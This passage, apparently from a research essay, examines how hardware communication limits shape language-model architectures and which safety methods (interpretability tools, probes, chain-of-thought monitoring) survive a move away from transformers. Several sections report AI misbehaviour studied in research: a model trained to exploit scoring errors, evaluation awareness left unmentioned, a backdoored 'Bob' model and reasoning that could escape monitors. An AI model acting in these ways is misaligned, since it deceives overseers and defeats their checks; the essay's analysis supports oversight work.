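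All four models in the table are transformers. Customers are buying this hardware without waiting for local models. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. A design with short connections can also fail commercially. In 2025, Tesla wound down Dojo, a training machine that linked its processors in a mesh. Elon Musk called its second generation an "evolutionary dead end", though later reports described a partial revival. Hardware with short connections makes local models easier to run, but so far it has mostly made transformers faster.

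### Fixing a trained model in metal

A more radical way to avoid the overhead of reading weights is to build them into the chip's wiring. Liu and colleagues have designed a chip that does this, the HNLPU, for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. The main obstacle is the cost of photomasks, the stencils that manufacturers use to print circuits. A straightforward design would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and more than 200 different sets of masks, at a cost of over $6 billion.

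Their solution works because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Suppose a neuron must compute 2a + 3b + 2c. The chip can wire a and c to one region and b to another, add up the inputs in each region, and then calculate 2(a + c) + 3b. Each neuron needs only 16 such regions, and only the connections from inputs to regions record the weights. Those connections sit in a few upper layers of metal, so all 16 chips in the system can share the masks for the other layers, including the most expensive ones. This cuts the cost of masks from $480 million to $65 million.

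The total one-off cost is $184 million, and a new set of weights costs $44.3 million. Liu and colleagues use the same method to estimate one-off costs of $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. They have laid out the circuits and simulated the system, but nobody has made the chips.

The reported speed is 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times the H100's 45. The system must process 216 texts at once to reach it, so each text gets about 1,160 tokens per second. That would still be very fast, but the cost comparison depends on the doubtful figure of 45 for the H100. Over three years, Liu and colleagues expect 12.7 times as many tokens per dollar if the weights never change, and 8.6 times with yearly updates. Those advantages would disappear if an H100 produced about 570 or 390 tokens per second, respectively, both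 below the single-user limit of 670. Building many copies would improve the economics by spreading the one-off cost. Liu and colleagues also estimate a 1,047-fold energy advantage, large enough that much of it would probably remain against a fairer baseline.

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture applies a similar idea to laptops and other small devices. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, would fit on one 520-square-millimetre chip made with an older, cheaper process, while Llama 2 7B would need eight smaller chips. Li calculates a 50-fold energy saving per operation, but only 10- to 15-fold for the whole system. The baseline for this comparison assumes no batching, which is reasonable for one person's laptop but not for a busy data centre. In a test on a reconfigurable chip, hard-wiring the multipliers reduced the logic by a factor of only 1.81, compared with 4.85 in the ideal calculation.

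In both designs, wiring costs would entrench the transformer. The HNLPU's yearly update replaces only the weights, and Liu and colleagues leave changes to the model's dimensions for future work. An operator that had bought such a chip would therefore have a strong reason to keep the same architecture and retrain the model, even if a better architecture appeared.

However, neither design removes the computation and data movement that attention requires. In the HNLPU, the on-chip cache, the connections to external memory and the links between chips use nearly two-thirds of the power, even though the performance tests used texts of only 2,000 tokens. Li's device leaves attention to the laptop's processor, which limits output to 10 to 20 tokens per second, although the connection between the device and the laptop could support well over 100. A recurrent model fixed in metal would avoid much of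 that bottleneck, but a manufacturer would have to be confident enough in the model to pay for its masks.

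## What model builders have chosen when communication was scarce

Released models were built with real budgets and real links, and they often show what builders did when bandwidth or memory ran short. It is less clear whether the shortage was the reason because, unlike in a matched comparison, nobody repeated the same project with faster links.

The best-known precedent is the move from recurrent networks to transformers after 2017. Transformers could train on a whole text in parallel, which made much better use of GPUs. The switch fits the argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker argues that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it ever more expensive to try something different.

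But transformers also won on quality. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced them, reported a better score on English-to-German translation than any earlier system, including combinations of several models. Linear recurrent layers offer a partial test of the two explanations, because they train in parallel and so avoid the old networks' handicap on GPUs. Builders still keep some attention, which suggests that the handicap was not the only problem. Purely recurrent models are poor at recalling exact details.

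The precedent also weakens the claim that wiring costs decide which architectures win. During generation, a transformer has to read a growing KV cache, which the recurrent networks it replaced did not have. Builders accepted more data movement in exchange for faster training and better results.

### DeepSeek and the slower links

The best-documented case of scarce bandwidth changing a model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that the links between GPUs in the same machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. About 160 gigabytes per second was usable in each direction, compared with about 40 for each GPU's connection to other machines.

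DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of a layer's 256 routed experts. If the experts were spread over eight machines, a token's eight experts could all be on different machines, and the system would have to send the token's vector over the slow network between them eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts on at most four machines for each token. The system sends one copy to each of those machines, and the faster links inside each machine pass it on to the right GPUs.

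This restriction is part of the model, not just of the software that runs it, so the wiring of DeepSeek's cluster limited what the model could compute. If the eight experts the router scores highest are on five machines, it has to replace at least one of them with a lower-scoring expert.

Other measures did not change the model's design. The engineers sent vectors to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction, and overlapped communication with arithmetic. They also designed a more accurate number format for this traffic, but dropped it because the conversions could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead.

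V3's compressed KV cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Export rules are a less convincing explanation for this compression, because the reductions that Zhao and colleagues list for the H800 affect its links and 64-bit arithmetic, not its memory, and every company that serves long texts needs memory for the cache.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far the links limit V3's speed. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that all tokens share, as a vector of about 7,000 numbers that takes one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, that takes

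(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches, so each of the 61 layers takes twice as long. A token then takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links in Nvidia's 72-GPU groups, the limit would be about 1,200. Most of that 18-fold difference comes from the faster links, with no change to the model. Both figures are theoretical and leave out attention, which takes up most of the time with long texts.

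### DeepSeek-V4

Zhao and colleagues named both recurrent layers and sparse attention as possible ways to handle very long texts. DeepSeek chose sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its next generation, describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through the model:

- In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry. A small, cheap scoring module ranks the entries for each new token, and attention reads only the best ones.
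- In heavily compressed attention, the model merges many more tokens into each entry but reads all the entries.

Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. If the groups had 4 and 100 tokens, for example, a million-token text would leave 250,000 compressed entries in a layer of the first kind and 10,000 in a layer of the second.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. V4's cache is about 2 per cent as large as that of a common form of attention in which heads are split into eight groups and each group shares keys and values. Some of the reduction comes from storing most of the cache in 8 bits rather than from V4's new layers.

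V4 also removed the limit on how many machines a token's experts could span. DeepSeek had written software that divides the experts into small groups and computes with one group while it sends tokens to the next. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this technique as with strong software that lacked it.

The technical report also calculates how much bandwidth is enough. For each expert a token is sent to, V4-Pro does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the token's vector and d is the expert's inner width, 3,072. That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte, so a chip that does 2,000 trillion operations per second needs about 325 gigabytes per second to hide the traffic completely behind computation. DeepSeek says bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck above that level and advises chip makers against increasing it unconditionally.

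The feature of V3 that came most directly from slow links lasted for one generation. Once DeepSeek could hide the communication, it let the router choose freely again. This is evidence against the idea that wiring pressure only pushes designs towards locality.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that reducing the computation in attention had made storage and data movement "increasingly prominent bottlenecks", especially for AI agents that work through very long texts. Several of the new model's layers share the same cache entries, which are stored in 4-bit form. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, a 437th of what DeepSeek's first model needed. At a million tokens, that is less than 0.9 gigabytes. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter. DeepSeek still describes both V4 and V4.1-Flash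 as transformers.

### How open models split in 2026

Other builders have dealt with the cache differently. Raschka's *Attention mechanism distribution* lists 27 open models that mix sliding-window layers with full attention and 15 that mix recurrent or linear layers with attention. The totals overstate the number of separate decisions, since seven of the 27 belong to Google's Gemma family and at least five of the 15 are Qwen models from Alibaba.

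The table draws mainly on *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) and on the release notes up to 4 December in *Blog and Notes* (Raschka, 2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | How it handles long texts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | February | Full attention in every layer |
| GLM-5 | February | Compressed cache and sparse attention, both from DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.5 | February | Three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer |
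| Ling 2.5 | February | Seven recurrent layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | July | 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | Recurrent layers and sparse attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | Sliding windows and sparse attention |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | September | Sliding windows and ordinary attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 recurrent layers and 24 sparse-attention layers |
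| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | November | Three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer |
| Amazon Ergo 1.1T | December | Sliding windows |

Alibaba's earlier hybrid, Qwen3-Next, was an alternative to the company's full-attention models. Raschka takes Qwen3.5 as a sign that the hybrid design had moved into Alibaba's main series. Alibaba released Qwen4 in early December. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes hybrids as a trend that seemed to be catching on everywhere at once.

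Kimi K3 is the largest hybrid in the table, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3*, by the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, calculates how much memory the model's recurrent layers save. If all 93 layers used K3's compressed attention, a million-token text would take about 105 gigabytes on each GPU. With attention in only 24 layers, it takes 27 gigabytes, plus 54 megabytes for the recurrent state.

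That is a large saving, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers, needs about a thirtieth as much cache. The comparison is rough because K3 is about five times as large and DeepSeek's 4-bit storage alone probably accounts for a factor of about four. Even so, recurrence is not the only way to get a small cache, and at the moment it isn't the most effective.

K3 still needs fast links despite its use of recurrence. The model sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Its builder, Moonshot AI, separately reduced that traffic by having the experts work on vectors of half the usual width, which halves both the data sent to them and the size of their weights. The company still recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 chips with fast connections (Kimi, 2026), as the theory of expert routing would predict.

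### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, dropped linear recurrent layers. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined them with full attention. Its M2 model, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*).

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax first argues that a model whose attention uses less compute will be worse at something. While MiniMax was developing Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't reveal the hybrid's weaknesses. According to LMSYS (2025), a group that works on software for serving models, MiniMax also tried mixing sliding-window and full attention while training M2, and that failed too.

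The remaining reasons, which LMSYS summarises, concern software. Recurrent layers are more sensitive to rounding, so their state is harder to store in few bits. Nobody had worked out how to combine them well with speculative decoding, in which a small module drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Recurrent layers also make it harder to reuse work from earlier requests (prefix caching).

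Prefix caching matters a great deal for cost because each request in a long coding session repeats almost everything that came before. With attention, the system can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the new text differs, because later tokens never change earlier entries. A recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so the system needs a copy of the state saved at or before the point where the text differs. Saving a copy at every token would eliminate recurrence's memory savings.

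Moonshot found a compromise for K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used serving program, saves K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so in practice memory use still grows somewhat with the length of the text. But more than 90 per cent of the input in Moonshot's coding workloads comes from the cache, and the company charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for new input. Caching had been an argument against recurrent layers in October 2025, but nine months later Moonshot could release the engineering for it along with the model.

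The quality objection is harder to settle. Less than a week after MiniMax's explanation appeared, Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*, which reported that its hybrid outperformed a transformer in matched tests. Torsten Scholak, a researcher who was building hybrids at the time, describes in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) the worry that a large laboratory's failure might mean months of wasted computing. MiniMax's and Moonshot's results may both be right, because the two companies used different recurrent layers and different tests. Moonshot published its comparison, while MiniMax relied more on its account of what went wrong.

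MiniMax, which had earlier switched from a hybrid to full attention, moved to sparse attention for M3. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported a promised 15.6-fold gain in response speed. Throughout these changes, the computing resources needed for long texts favored less demanding forms of attention.

### Other explanations for these choices

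Many of the hybrids and sparse models come from Chinese laboratories whose access to the best chips is limited by export controls, so their choices might be weak evidence of what a company with plenty of fast links would do. But Nvidia, which makes those links, also builds hybrids. Raschka notes that 23 of the 52 layers in its Nemotron 3 Nano are linear recurrent and only 6 use attention. IBM's Granite 4 is also a hybrid. Storing and reading a cache takes memory and time for every developer, and this probably explains more of the trend than the shortage of links does.

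Existing software, by contrast, favors full attention. MiniMax argued against hybrids partly on the grounds that software for serving models had been developed around attention, a modern example of Hooker's lottery. Full attention may therefore have survived in some models because it was easier to deploy. Moonshot had to write new software before it could serve K3 cheaply, and a smaller company might not have been able to.

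Laboratories also copy one another. Moonshot's K2 scaled up the DeepSeek-V3 design, and GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's attention methods. K3.1 Pro then combined Moonshot's recurrent layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, and GLM-5.3-Flash did much the same. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* adopts Moonshot's recurrent layer and three-to-one ratio, but the tests it describes did not compare a hybrid with a transformer. A dozen similar models may therefore reflect only two or three independent judgements.

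Evidence is most limited for the strongest models. Moonshot ranks its own K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, whose developers publish little about the models' architecture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for protecting "algorithmic secrets", and Raschka was responding to that call in early December. OpenAI and Google have released open models that mix sliding windows with full attention, but their flagship models may be built differently, as the unconfirmed report of looping in GPT-6 Astra suggests.

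### Adaptation or the start of a replacement

According to the public record, scarce communication has led builders to change the transformer considerably but not to replace it. They have restricted expert routing and later lifted the restrictions, shrunk the cache several hundredfold, and replaced about three-quarters of the attention layers in some models. All the models still have a way to fetch information from far back in the text, feed-forward layers or experts, and some form of residual stream.

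This could also be the first stage of the transformer's replacement. M2 used full attention in every layer, K3 in about a quarter and K3.1 Pro in none, since its remaining attention layers read only selected tokens. DeepSeek's engineers describe V4 as a "local-processing backbone augmented with compressed global context", which is far from a network in which every token reads every other. If the global part keeps shrinking, the transformer could disappear gradually rather than in a single release.

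If quality stays equal, the share of layers that use attention should show whether builders are replacing the transformer or only adapting it. If they are replacing it, the share should keep falling as models and texts grow, until somebody releases a frontier model that can no longer look up individual earlier tokens and is as good as one that can. If they are only adapting it, the share should level off, and further gains should come from making the remaining attention more efficient.

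The ratio of recurrent to attention layers has levelled off so far. Kimi Linear had 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers in October 2025. The much larger K3 stayed close to that ratio, and K3.1 Pro changed the attention layers without reducing their number. AliceAI used a ratio of three to one in November 2026. Ling 2.5 showed that builders can go further, with a ratio of seven to one, but these later models did not follow it. This favours adaptation, but only weakly, because the period is little more than a year and the ratio could have stayed steady just because builders copied each other.

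A levelling-off would not show that wiring costs caused the change. A better test would be a builder with ample memory and very fast links. If that builder returned to full attention in every layer, as DeepSeek returned to free routing, wiring costs had probably kept recurrent layers in use. If it kept the recurrent layers, the better explanation would be that they improve the model, as the matched comparisons at 7 and 48 billion parameters suggest.

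## What each safety method assumes about the model

A new architecture strands a safety method only if it lacks something the method reads or changes. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations, is the most exposed field. Transformers suit this work because researchers can separately study what each layer adds to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the field's aims as largely independent of architecture, but its best-known techniques as focused almost entirely on transformers. Methods that examine only a model's outputs and actions assume much less about how it is built.

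### Attention heads and circuits

In attention-head analysis, researchers can plot a head's attention weights to see which earlier words it reads. They can also ablate the head, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the model does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed very little.

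Ablation needs separate attention heads that researchers can switch off one at a time. Attention plots need explicit weights between pairs of words, which a recurrent state doesn't provide. But these plots were never reliable explanations on their own. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, which was one reason researchers turned to ablation.

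A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. At the second B, another head finds the position with that record and copies C from it. A recurrent network could solve the same problem by storing "C follows B" in its state, but it would have no attention heads where researchers could look for the circuit.

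### Methods that read or change activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. In a transformer, the most useful ones to read are usually those in the residual stream. At the end, the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. For any layer *l*, the final vector is

h_final = h_l + (everything the layers after *l* add)

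The logit lens uses this structure, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains. It applies the output matrix to h_l, as if the remaining layers had added nothing, and shows which word the model would predict at that point. Early layers may store information in a different format, so the tuned lens first applies a small trained correction for each layer. A more recent version, the Jacobian lens, multiplies h_l by the average effect that a small change at layer *l* has on the final vectors at that position and later ones. This shows which words the current activations tend to promote, even if the model won't write them next. All three methods need a running vector that the layers share and an output vocabulary to translate it into.

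A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries, which researchers call features, correspond to recognisable concepts. The method must read from a fixed place in the model where vectors of the same size and format keep appearing. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it uses them to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input.

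*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Its cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer, and every feature can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature's input in the graph is the sum of its incoming links. This holds only if everything between the features is linear, so the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a model that also takes images.

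Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph shows only that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. They fill it by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the word the model is processing and one at the word it attends to. Here, one important pair matched names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the pair's feature on "Sally" within the relevant heads' matching step, the model gave generic aunt names instead. The extension makes attribution graphs much more informative, but also ties them more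 closely to attention.

Linear recurrent layers offer something similar to freeze. If the state starts at zero and follows S_t = A_t·S_{t−1} + b_t, then after three tokens it is

S_3 = A_3·A_2·b_1 + A_3·b_2 + b_3

If the A's are held fixed, whatever the first token wrote is always multiplied by A_3·A_2 by the time it reaches the third state, much as a frozen attention weight multiplies a value. *DeltaTrace* (2026) also traces contributions back through the keys, values and gates of Gated DeltaNet. A nonlinear recurrent network has no such fixed factors, because the effect of an early token depends on the state at every later step. Researchers could use the local slope at each step instead, but after hundreds of steps the result might hold only for very small changes.

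A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of a text or the model. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which a model's activations revealed deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Probes need labelled examples and a vector to read. They can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector changes behaviour by adding a direction to the activations, for instance making a refusal more or less likely. This works only if that direction affects later computation.

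To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, they might copy the vector at the building's name from a prompt about the Colosseum into a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For this to work, the information has to be somewhere researchers can find, usually at a particular layer and token position. If it is spread out or stored in several places, patching one place may not change the output.

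Some of today's transformers already make patching harder. In a mixture of experts, a changed activation can alter which experts the router selects later. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the copied information from that of the new routing.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method from Anthropic, translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method.

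A verbaliser model turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor model tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Each starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word's vector, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The method therefore needs a model fluent in language, a fixed layer to read, and activations that fit where a word's vector would go.

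What an NLA's descriptions reveal depends on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint revealed this motive, while descriptions from a later layer included only individual habits that resulted from it. The descriptions can also contain false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the method to several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of these claims. Reading several places should also help with architectures that spread information more widely.

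### Methods that read text or judge behaviour

Chain-of-thought monitoring has a person or program look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why it can work. A model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, or it may be unable to do a hard task without writing it out. The second reason gives stronger assurance, but it depends on the architecture. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers while the model processes a token. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the text, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason in internal vectors might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

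Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or another model, prefer. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge and revise answers according to them. Both methods need answers to judge and weights to adjust, and any developer who has trained a language model has both, whatever its architecture.

Behavioural evaluations measure what a model does in chosen situations, and red-teaming looks for inputs that make it fail. Neither needs access to the model's internals, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had NLA outputs with signs that the model recognised the test, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Developers could still run the same evaluations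 on an architecture that NLAs could not read, but they would lose one check on the results.

### Verdicts for four architectures

In the table below, "works as it is" means the procedure stays the same, even if researchers must retrain the tool for each model. "Works after refitting" means they must change where the tool reads or acts. A method "must be redesigned" if its purpose still makes sense but needs a new technique, and "has nothing to act on" if the model lacks what the method studies. The nonlinear recurrent network is a plain one without a residual stream. The cellular model is a hypothetical one that can read a question and write an answer. Most verdicts for these two are inferences from how the methods work, since nobody has built a frontier model of either kind.

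| Method | Hybrid | Looped transformer | Nonlinear recurrent network | Cellular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-head analysis | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Has nothing to act on | Has nothing to act on |
| Logit and tuned lenses | Works as it is | Works after refitting | Must be redesigned | Must be redesigned |
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Works as it is | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Must be redesigned |
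| Attribution graphs | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Must be redesigned | Must be redesigned |
| Probes and steering vectors | Works as it is | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Works after refitting |
| Activation patching | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Works after refitting |
| Natural language autoencoders | Works as it is | Works after refitting | Works after refitting | Must be redesigned |
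| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Works as it is | Works as it is | Must be redesigned | Has nothing to act on |
| Preference training and written principles | Works as it is | Works as it is | Works as it is | Works as it is |
| Behavioural evaluations and red-teaming | Works as it is | Works as it is | Works as it is | Works as it is |

Hybrids keep the residual stream, so most tools can still read from it as usual. But the recurrent state blends information from many tokens, and copying it from one prompt to another moves all of that information together. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) introduces two ways to handle this: dropping either the KV cache or the recurrent state, and combining the cache from one text with the state from another. Without the recurrent state, the models lost the language, persona and tone they were supposed to use.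 *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear layers help construct the query that attention uses to look something up. Someone who studied only the attention heads could therefore see the lookup but miss much of the reason for it.

In a looped transformer, the same layers run repeatedly, so researchers have to specify both the layer and the pass to identify one point in the computation. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that ran four layers eight times to follow a chain of links. They trained probes at all 32 points and could read successive links as the passes went on. The same layer therefore handled different contents on different passes, so a dictionary trained on the first pass might not work on the last.

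Treating every pass as a separate set of layers solves that problem but makes some tools larger. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows in proportion to L² + 3L, where L is the number of layers. For Nanbeige4.2-3B, this is 550 with 22 layers and 2,068 with 44 layer applications, so the transcoder would be nearly four times as large. An ordinary 44-layer transformer of the same width would need a transcoder of the same size.

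The verdict on monitoring looped models assumes a small, fixed number of passes. Nanbeige applies layers 44 times per token, so its chain of unwritten steps can be no longer than that of a model with 44 different layers. If a model could loop without limit before writing a word, hard reasoning would no longer have to appear in the text. A nonlinear recurrent network raises the same problem because its state can carry a long sequential computation from token to token, regardless of what it writes. A monitor could still catch any reasoning in the text, but there would be no guarantee that hard reasoning would appear there.

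A plain recurrent network still has a position for each token, but it may have only one layer. With one layer, applying the output matrix to the state gives the model's actual prediction, so the logit lens adds nothing. A redesigned lens might show which words the state will promote many tokens later. Many modern recurrent designs stack their layers along a residual stream, and the ordinary lenses would work on those.

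Recurrent networks also have a history of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that described small recurrent networks as finite-state automata, meaning a list of states with rules for moving between them. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Researchers can build on this work, but it isn't ready to use on a frontier model.

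Cellular models have neither layers nor token positions in the usual sense. If a word enters at one cell and each cell reads its eight neighbours, then after ten updates the word can affect a square of 21 by 21 cells, or 441 cells. A concept could be a pattern that spans many cells and moves across the grid. A sparse autoencoder that read one cell at a time would miss it, so researchers would need a dictionary of patterns that can be recognised anywhere on the grid. Image-recognition networks that apply the same filters across a picture are a useful precedent, since circuit research began with them. Patching would be easier in one respect, because changes spread slowly, which limits where researchers have to look for their effects. But if the grid ran for a thousand updates and then wrote only the answer, a chain-of-thought monitor would have no reasoning to read.

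### Losing tools and losing findings

A change of architecture has a limited effect on trained tools, because researchers replace most of them with every new model anyway. They fit each sparse autoencoder, tuned lens or NLA to the activations of one model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, had to train new transcoders for Gemma-3-4b-it before tracing its circuits. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a full cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,844 hours on a single H100. A laboratory that changed architecture would have to repeat such training, but it would also have to repeat it for a new transformer.

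The larger potential loss is knowledge of how particular circuits work. Knowing how attention heads in the induction circuit copy a repeated sequence may not help much in understanding how a recurrent state does it. Broader findings are more likely to carry over, such as the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction among their activations. Another is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, though Barez and colleagues list its presence in recurrent states as an open question. They also report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and some circuit evaluations to recurrent models, with varying success.

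Lessons about evidence, such as the need to test an explanation by intervening, carry over completely to other architectures, but knowledge of transformer circuits is itself quite limited. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward networks in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half the test prompts. The methods most closely tied to attention are therefore still some way from fully explaining even a small transformer.

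NLAs depend less on attention and have already helped in audits. In the test with the hidden motive, automated auditors with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. For hybrids and looped transformers, the main risk is that a laboratory releases a new design before anyone has adapted such methods to it. Auditors would then have to work without them when they know least about the model.

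## Experiments that moved interpretability methods to other architectures

Researchers have applied many interpretability methods to models that are not ordinary transformers, most often Mamba and other models with linear recurrent layers. The methods usually worked, though researchers sometimes had to examine a different part of the model. But most of the models were small, and nearly all were closely related to the transformer.

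### Steering, lenses and hidden knowledge

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, two families of language models that use linear recurrence instead of ordinary attention. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, and compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

The steering test covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Adding a steering vector changed the probability of that answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. At the larger model size, the effects were smaller in RWKV than in Llama 2 but more consistent. In Llama 2, stronger steering did not always produce a larger change.

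Researchers can also steer a recurrent model through the compressed state it passes from token to token. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states produced by two opposite prompts and added it once, just before the model's reply. When they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV told a story in French about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

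They trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and the predictions improved with depth. In Mamba's first layers, the lenses mostly showed the input word. Recurrence doesn't cause this. It happens because Mamba, like some transformers, uses the same matrix to read words in and write them out.

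In the third test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when the name was "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions, then checked whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, the transformer. A detector for flagging the Bob questions as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.79 against 0.84. This test comes closest to a safety application, because the probe recovers an answer the model has learned not to give.

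### Do the same features appear?

A steering vector can work in two models that represent the world quite differently. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for a closer match by comparing individual features. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data, and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

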